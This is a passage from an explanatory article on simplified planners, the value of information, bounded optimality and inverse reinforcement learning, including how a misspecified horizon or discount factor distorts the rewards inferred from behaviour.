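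In such a task, an action's value under random play is proportional to the chance that random choices will then succeed. That chance is zero only if success has become impossible. So if any action keeps success possible, the action with the highest value does too, and choosing it at every step leads to success.

The theorem doesn't cover the +10/−10 example because that example has three different payoffs. The result can also fail when actions have random outcomes. Suppose A leads to a choice between certain success and certain failure, while B succeeds with probability 0.6. Under random play, A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.6, so the planner picks B, even though A always succeeds if the planner then chooses correctly.

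A language model solving a mathematics problem meets the theorem's conditions, since each token extends the text deterministically and a checker marks the final answer right or wrong. He and colleagues based a training method on the theorem and tested it on three sets of competition problems. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the share solved in one attempt by 8.2 percentage points over existing methods, and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts by 16.8 percentage points. These results support the theorem only indirectly, because the method samples actions instead of always taking the best one, and it relies on the model's prior training to estimate the values, since random tokens almost never form a correct solution.

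### Observations that pay off only together

Unlike a hindsight planner, a rollout planner can value information, but only to the extent that its base policy would use it. In the two-door example described earlier, if the base policy opens a random door, buying the clue scores 5 − 1 = 4, so the planner takes the 7 and leaves. If the base policy opens the door the clue indicates, buying the clue scores 9.

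A common base policy for collecting information is to stop and choose whatever looks best. The value of one more observation is then

$$\nu = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i m_i'\right] - \max_i m_i,$$

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is the current estimate for option *i* and *m<sub>i</sub>′* is the estimate after the observation. Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, call this the knowledge gradient. Choosing the observation with the highest value is optimal if the planner can make only one. If it can make several, the rule has the same weakness as other rollouts, because it assumes that the next observation will be the last.

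Suppose a firm can keep its old machine or buy a new one. The new machine is equally likely to be good, which would gain the firm 10, or bad, which would lose it 30. The firm should buy only if the probability that the machine is good exceeds 0.75. A test gives the right verdict 70% of the time. One good result raises the probability to 0.7, so the firm would keep its old machine whatever the result, and the value of one test is zero.

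Two good results raise the probability to about 0.84, and the firm would then buy. The chance of two good results is 0.49 for a good machine and 0.09 for a bad one, so two tests are worth

$$0.5 \times 0.49 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 0.09 \times 30 = 1.1.$$

If each test costs 0.2, the firm can run one and pay for a second only if the first result is good. This costs 0.3 on average and leaves a gain of 0.8. A one-step planner gains nothing, because by its calculation the first test isn't worth paying for. Replanning doesn't help, because the planner's beliefs don't change without a test.

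The value is exactly zero here because a test has only two possible results. With normally distributed measurements, an extreme result could always change the decision, but the value of one measurement can still be negligible. Suppose one option is known to be worth 1, and the other has an estimated value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If measurements of the second option have a standard deviation of 10, one measurement is worth less than 10<sup>−25</sup>, while 100 are worth about 0.025. Even a tiny cost per measurement stops the one-step planner, although taking all 100 would be worthwhile at a cost of up to 0.00025 each.

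*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) credits Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz with observing in 1984 that information need not have diminishing returns. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) showed that when there are many identical options, it is often better to ignore some of them. Suppose the firm has ten such machines to choose from, can buy at most one, and has ten free tests. Testing each machine once is worth nothing, but testing five of them twice each is worth about 3.1, because there is an 82% chance that at least one passes both tests.

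Frazier and Powell also found that diminishing returns set in once each option has been measured enough times. The one-step rule is safer from then on. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, derived a performance bound for the one-step rule under a form of diminishing returns.

Powell and Ryzhov suggest valuing several repetitions of an observation together when returns are not yet diminishing. In the single-machine example, two tests are worth 0.55 each, well above the cost of 0.2, so the planner runs one and then recalculates.

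This remedy can stop too early because it treats the tests as a fixed batch. After one bad result, the probability that the machine is good falls to 0.3, and no batch is worth its full cost. But the firm could run up to three more tests and stop at the first bad result. That plan is worth 0.46 and costs 0.33 on average, so continuing is worthwhile. To find such a plan, the planner has to account for its later decisions about whether to keep testing. This is easy for one machine, because only the difference between the numbers of good and bad results matters. With ten machines, the planner must track ten such differences, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tests.

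## What a simplified planner can be said to maximize

Every planner described so far maximizes its surrogate objective, at least approximately. Its behaviour may also amount to maximizing expected utility with a different utility function or different beliefs. If it does, the planner is coherent and differs from the designer only in its utility function or beliefs.

Saying that a planner maximizes expected utility is informative only if there are restrictions on the utility and probabilities, because any policy maximizes a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does. The usual restrictions are that the utility applies to whole courses of events and stays the same over time, and that the probabilities change only in response to evidence and don't depend on the utility.

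| Simplification | Closest reading as expected-utility maximization | Does the reading hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | The world ends with probability 1 − γ after each step | Yes. A planner certain of this risk has no reason to revise it, however long the world lasts |
| Fixed horizon with a set end date | Nothing after the end date matters | Yes. The date, and so the utility, stays the same |
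| Moving horizon | Nothing after the next *H* steps matters | At each step, but not over time, because the utility changes with every step |
| Single-outcome determinization | Every action is certain to have its chosen outcome | Only until something else happens. The next plan then restores the same certainty |
| All-outcomes determinization | Every action is certain to have whichever outcome suits the plan | No. The belief depends on the goal |
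| Planning on averages | Every uncertain quantity is certain to equal its mean | Usually only until the quantity turns out differently. In linear problems with quadratic costs, the actions are optimal under the true probabilities too |
| Hindsight optimization | The whole future will become known after the next action | For one action. The information then fails to arrive |
| Rollouts | The base policy will take over after the next action | For one action. The planner then chooses again |

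Single-outcome planning breaks the rules for updating beliefs. In blocksworld, the planner's model assigns zero probability to dropping a block, however many blocks the robot has already dropped. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for this updating, is undefined for such an event because it would require dividing by zero.

All-outcomes planning fails in a different way, because it can make choices that no single belief about the probabilities explains. Suppose a ticket costs 0.9 and pays 1 if a coin lands heads. The planner buys it because the best outcome leaves a profit of 0.1. It would also buy a ticket at the same price that pays 1 on tails. The first purchase makes sense only if heads has a probability above 0.9, and the second only if tails does, but the two probabilities can't both be that high.

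Hindsight planners and rollout planners can use the right utility function and the right probabilities for everything outside themselves, but they make wrong assumptions about their own future. A hindsight planner evaluates each action as if it will have full information about how chance events turn out before it chooses its later actions. A rollout planner assumes that it will follow a fixed base policy after the current action, although it will actually replan at each step.

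### The written objective as the goal

The build-or-work problem is a good test of what to call a planner's goal. The planner can work for a reward of 1 per step, or spend 5 steps building a machine that then yields 3 per step. With a horizon of 7 steps and no tail value, it works forever and never builds the machine.

One view is that this planner has the designer's goal, total reward, and pursues it badly. The best argument for this view is that the planner builds a machine if someone raises the horizon to 8 and changes nothing else. If it really disliked machines, it would still avoid them when searching further ahead. This view also explains why it makes sense to speak of planning loss, since earning 100 instead of 285 over 100 steps is a loss only if the total is what counts.

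The code alone doesn't show whether a 7-day horizon is part of the planner's goal or a shortcut, because it contains the horizon just as it contains the rewards. For a workshop that closes in a week, the horizon would be part of the goal. The distinction depends on the designer's intentions, which may be vague. A designer who years ago set the discount factor γ to 0.99 may no longer know whether they chose it to express a preference or to make training stable.

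More computation also doesn't expose every error. With a faster classical planner, FF-Replan would still send the climber down without a ladder, because determinization removes the probabilities and a longer search can't recover them.

### Behaviour as the goal

Economists often take the opposite approach and infer what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, from the 1930s and 1940s, made this idea precise. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require knowing the designer's intentions. A firm that sells machines gains little from knowing that the planner's "real" goal is the highest total, since the planner will never buy a machine.

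On this view, the 7-step planner is simply impatient. A planner that discounts over an infinite future also declines the machine if γ is below about 0.803. The 7-step planner would build a second machine that takes 4 steps to build and yields the same as the first, because its total would be 9 rather than 7. A discounting planner would also build it if γ is above about 0.760. A discount factor of 0.78 therefore accounts for both choices so far.

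The goal inferred from the first two choices, maximizing reward discounted at γ = 0.78, wrongly predicts two other choices. Offered 1 now or 1.01 six steps later, the 7-step planner waits, because it doesn't discount within its window. A planner that discounts at γ = 0.78 would wait only if the later reward exceeded about 4.4. Offered 1 now or a million eight steps later, the 7-step planner takes the 1, because the million falls outside its window. The discounting planner would wait, because the million is still worth about 137,000 after discounting.

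A more complicated utility could fit all four choices, but it would have to change at every step as the planner's window moves, and it would be little more than a description of the program. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept revealed preference as an approximation that is often good enough. They object that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that the person wanted to fail. Revealed preference can't represent that kind of failure, so it can't describe the never-building planner as making a mistake.

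### The simplification as the right choice

A third view accounts for the time that computing takes. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald argued in 1991 that a machine should treat each computation as an action, worth taking only if it is expected to improve the next decision by more than is lost through the delay. To make this practical, they assumed that the machine would act right after its next computation. This is a one-step shortcut, like the one that undervalues a first test when only two tests together can change a decision.

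Russell and Devika Subramanian moved the choice from computations to whole programs in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program ℓ is bounded optimal if it does best among all the programs that a given machine can run:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E).$$

Here *M* is the machine, *L<sub>M</sub>* is the set of programs it can run, and *V* is the expected utility of the resulting behaviour in the environments *E*, including any losses from acting late. The strongest argument for this view is that no standard of rationality can require more than the best available program. Russell and Subramanian showed how to construct such programs efficiently for one class of designs. They also defined a weaker standard, under which a program may run on a machine that is faster by a constant factor.

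Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people, arguing that some apparent irrationality is a good use of limited time and mental effort. In their reply to critics, they describe the approach as a method for finding plausible mental mechanisms, not as a claim that people are optimal.

Whether the never-building planner's shorter horizon is a mistake depends on the rewards and the search time. With two actions available at each step, the 8-step planner has 256 sequences to search and the 7-step planner has 128. Suppose the search takes up nearly all the time between actions, so the 8-step planner acts about half as often. Once it has built the machine, it earns 3 per action, or about 1.5 in the time that the 7-step planner earns 1. The shorter horizon is therefore a mistake even after accounting for search time.

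If the machine yields only 1.1 per step, the planner will build it only if its horizon is at least 56 steps. A full search at that horizon would examine about 560 trillion times as many sequences as the 7-step search, for a gain of 10%, so the 7-step planner is the better choice among planners that search every sequence.

But bounded optimality compares all the programs the hardware can run, and some of them do better than a plain short search. A 7-step planner that adds a tail value of more than 1 for a finished machine builds the one that yields 3. For the planner to build the one that yields 1.1, the tail value must be more than 4.8. Either change adds almost no computation. Hardware limits can justify a short search, but they seldom justify assigning no value to everything after it.

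Bounded optimality can show that a shortcut serves a goal well, but it also can't replace the first view, because *V* has to score programs by an objective that someone supplies. Here that objective was total reward, which is what the designer wanted. If it had been reward over the next 7 steps, never building would have been optimal.

### What an observer would infer

The problem becomes practical when an observer tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward function that explains the observed actions, which requires an assumption about how the agent plans.

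Suppose an observer knows what work and the machine yield, and sees that the agent never builds. If the observer assumes a horizon of 7, this behavior needs no further explanation. If the observer assumes a longer horizon *H*, without discounting, they must infer some hidden cost of building, such as a dislike of machines. Building would earn 3(*H* − 5) and working earns *H*, so the hidden cost must be at least 2*H* − 15, which is 1 for an assumed horizon of 8 and 185 for an assumed horizon of 100. A helper that acted on this inferred cost would keep machines away from an agent that would benefit greatly from one.

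Even a correct assumption about how an agent plans leaves its reward ambiguous, because different rewards can produce exactly the same choice probabilities (*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, 2025). Researchers therefore add a restriction, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Observing the agent in several environments also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, if the environments differ enough in how actions change the state, the learned reward carries over to new environments even when it isn't fully determined.

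### One policy, many pairs of planner and reward

Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help identify its reward if the observer knows nothing about how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner as any function *p* that turns a reward function *R* into a policy. An observer who has seen the complete policy π knows only that *p*(*R*) = π. For every policy and every reward, some planner satisfies this equation, such as the one that ignores the reward and always returns π.

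The agent that never builds therefore fits all of the following pairs, among others:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Looks 7 steps ahead | 1 per step for working, 3 per step from the machine |
| Discounts an infinite future at 0.78 | The same |
| Always works, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Maximizes the immediate reward | 1 for working, 0 for anything else |
| Minimizes the immediate reward | −1 for working, 0 for anything else |

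Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. With a few more instructions, any such program can apply the planner to the reward to produce the policy. A few further instructions can turn the policy into any of the last three pairs in the table. The shortest programs for these pairs are therefore never much longer than the one for the simplest explanation.

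Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimize instead of maximize also takes only a few instructions, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the useless ones, because it must describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation would have to include the size of such effects.

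The paper acknowledges a loophole in its argument. A program's length depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. But designing that language would require already knowing which explanation is reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about a helper that knows nothing about the true reward. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or way of planning, which it can't get from observation alone.

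A designer can often avoid this problem for an artificial planner by reading its code, but nobody can look up a person's horizon this way. If the program has a horizon of 7, the designer knows *p*, and only the ordinary ambiguity about rewards remains.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) makes its assumptions about planning explicit. Its agents have unknown utilities and beliefs, choose with some random noise, and may discount a reward at delay *d* by 1/(1 + *kd*). This hyperbolic discounting leads to time inconsistency, which a "sophisticated" agent foresees and a "naive" one doesn't. The paper's program assigns a probability to every combination of these features, given the observed actions.

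In one example, an agent sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and stops there instead. A perfect planner would not take this route for either destination, because another branch of the donut shop is closer to the start. A naive agent might take it, because it prefers the cafe from a distance but gives in to temptation near the donut shop. A sophisticated agent with similar preferences takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

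In another example, the agent chooses donuts twice and the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the visit to the cafe as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. That is only slightly better than even, but it rises if the observer starts by assuming that very noisy choices are less likely.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain behaviour like this. After seeing the agent choose the cafe, participants rated explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the most plausible. This suggests that the model's assumptions resemble the ones people make about each other, though it can't show that those assumptions are true.

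The length of the lookahead can be inferred along with the reward. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their program learned one reward function and several policies that planned to different depths, then estimated which depth people used in each situation. They note that a cutoff isn't equivalent to any exponential discount, so adjusting γ alone could not represent these depths.

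On situations held back from training, the program predicted 64.7% of actions in the street task, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited lookahead. In the highway task the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. The estimated depths also correlated with people's reports of anxiety and impulsiveness.

These results are good evidence that the method predicts behaviour better, but weaker evidence that it finds the true depths. A program that combines several policies can fit behaviour better simply because it is more flexible. Each policy also used a learned estimate of everything beyond its depth, so even the shallowest one didn't ignore the future.

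### Assuming the wrong discount factor

An observer who has the right kind of model may still get a number wrong. Suppose a person cares about the future with a discount factor of 0.99 but plans with 0.9. The person can go straight to a destination for a reward of 1, or take a detour that pays 18 on the first step and costs 18 on the second. The detour is worth

$$\text{at } 0.9:\; 18 - 0.9 \times 18 = 1.8, \qquad \text{at } 0.99:\; 18 - 0.99 \times 18 = 0.18.$$

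The person takes the detour, which is a mistake by their own standards. An observer who assumes that the person plans with a discount factor of 0.99 can't infer the true reward, because a person with that reward and discount factor would take the direct route. The observer might instead conclude that the detour gives a reward of 0 and then 2, for a value of 1.98. A helper that maximizes this inferred reward would recommend the detour, which gives the person 0.18 when 1 was available.

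Watching the person for longer wouldn't reveal the error, because the two rewards lead to the same behaviour. At a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 1.8 under both, and the person has only one action available at its second step. This is an example of potential shaping, which moves reward between steps in a way that cancels out at one particular discount factor.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that if the observer's discount factor γ is wrong, none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. But some of these models assume that people choose better actions more often but not always, and in those a wrong estimate of the amount of noise does no harm. They call the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily,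 and γ is hard to infer from behaviour.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that a small error in the discount factor γ can cause a large error in the inferred reward, a possibility the 2022 result had left open. The paper measures the distance between two rewards from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed γ is wrong by any amount, the error in the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference.

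This is a worst case. In the detour example, rewards of 18 were enough to mislead the observer when the assumed factor changed from 0.9 to 0.99. If the two factors were 0.99 and 0.991, a reversal of the same size would need rewards of about 1,600 that almost cancel out. People may rarely have such preferences, and an observer who rules them out in advance can do better. For example, the 2022 proof doesn't apply if only one transition carries a reward, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. The hidden cost of building also grew gradually with the error in the assumed horizon, because only one quantity was unknown.

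Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, found that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, its behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about its reward to identify the correct optimal policy. The result applies to the hyperbolic discounters that Evans and colleagues studied, so Evans and colleagues' method has to rely partly on its starting assumptions.

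### A wrong horizon that imitates better

A deliberately wrong discount factor can help a learner copy an expert. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) tested this on four kinds of grid world, with ten random environments of each. The expert planned perfectly with γ = 0.99. The learner saw some of the expert's actions, inferred a reward using one of several discount factors, and then planned with that reward and discount factor. Xu and colleagues counted the states in which the learner and the expert chose different actions.

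Xu and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. With both, a discount factor below 0.99 gave the fewest differences in all four kinds of environment and at every amount of data. As the data increased, the best factor fell and then rose. They suggest that a learner with very few examples needs a long horizon to generalize to states it hasn't seen. Cross-validation found a nearly optimal factor.

A lower discount factor γ reduces overfitting because fewer policies can be optimal, as in planning with an estimated model. Xu and colleagues proved that the number of possible optimal policies also rises with γ when the reward, rather than the transition probabilities, is unknown.

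Xu and colleagues measured whether the learner acts like the expert, whereas Skalse and Abate asked whether it finds the right reward. A learner can act like the expert without finding the right reward, as in the detour example, where the observer's reward reproduces the person's choice exactly but doesn't capture what the person wants. Xu and colleagues recommend learning the reward and the discount factor together. The learned reward is then safe to use only with the discount factor learned alongside it, because two rewards that lead to the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9 can lead to opposite choices at 0.99.
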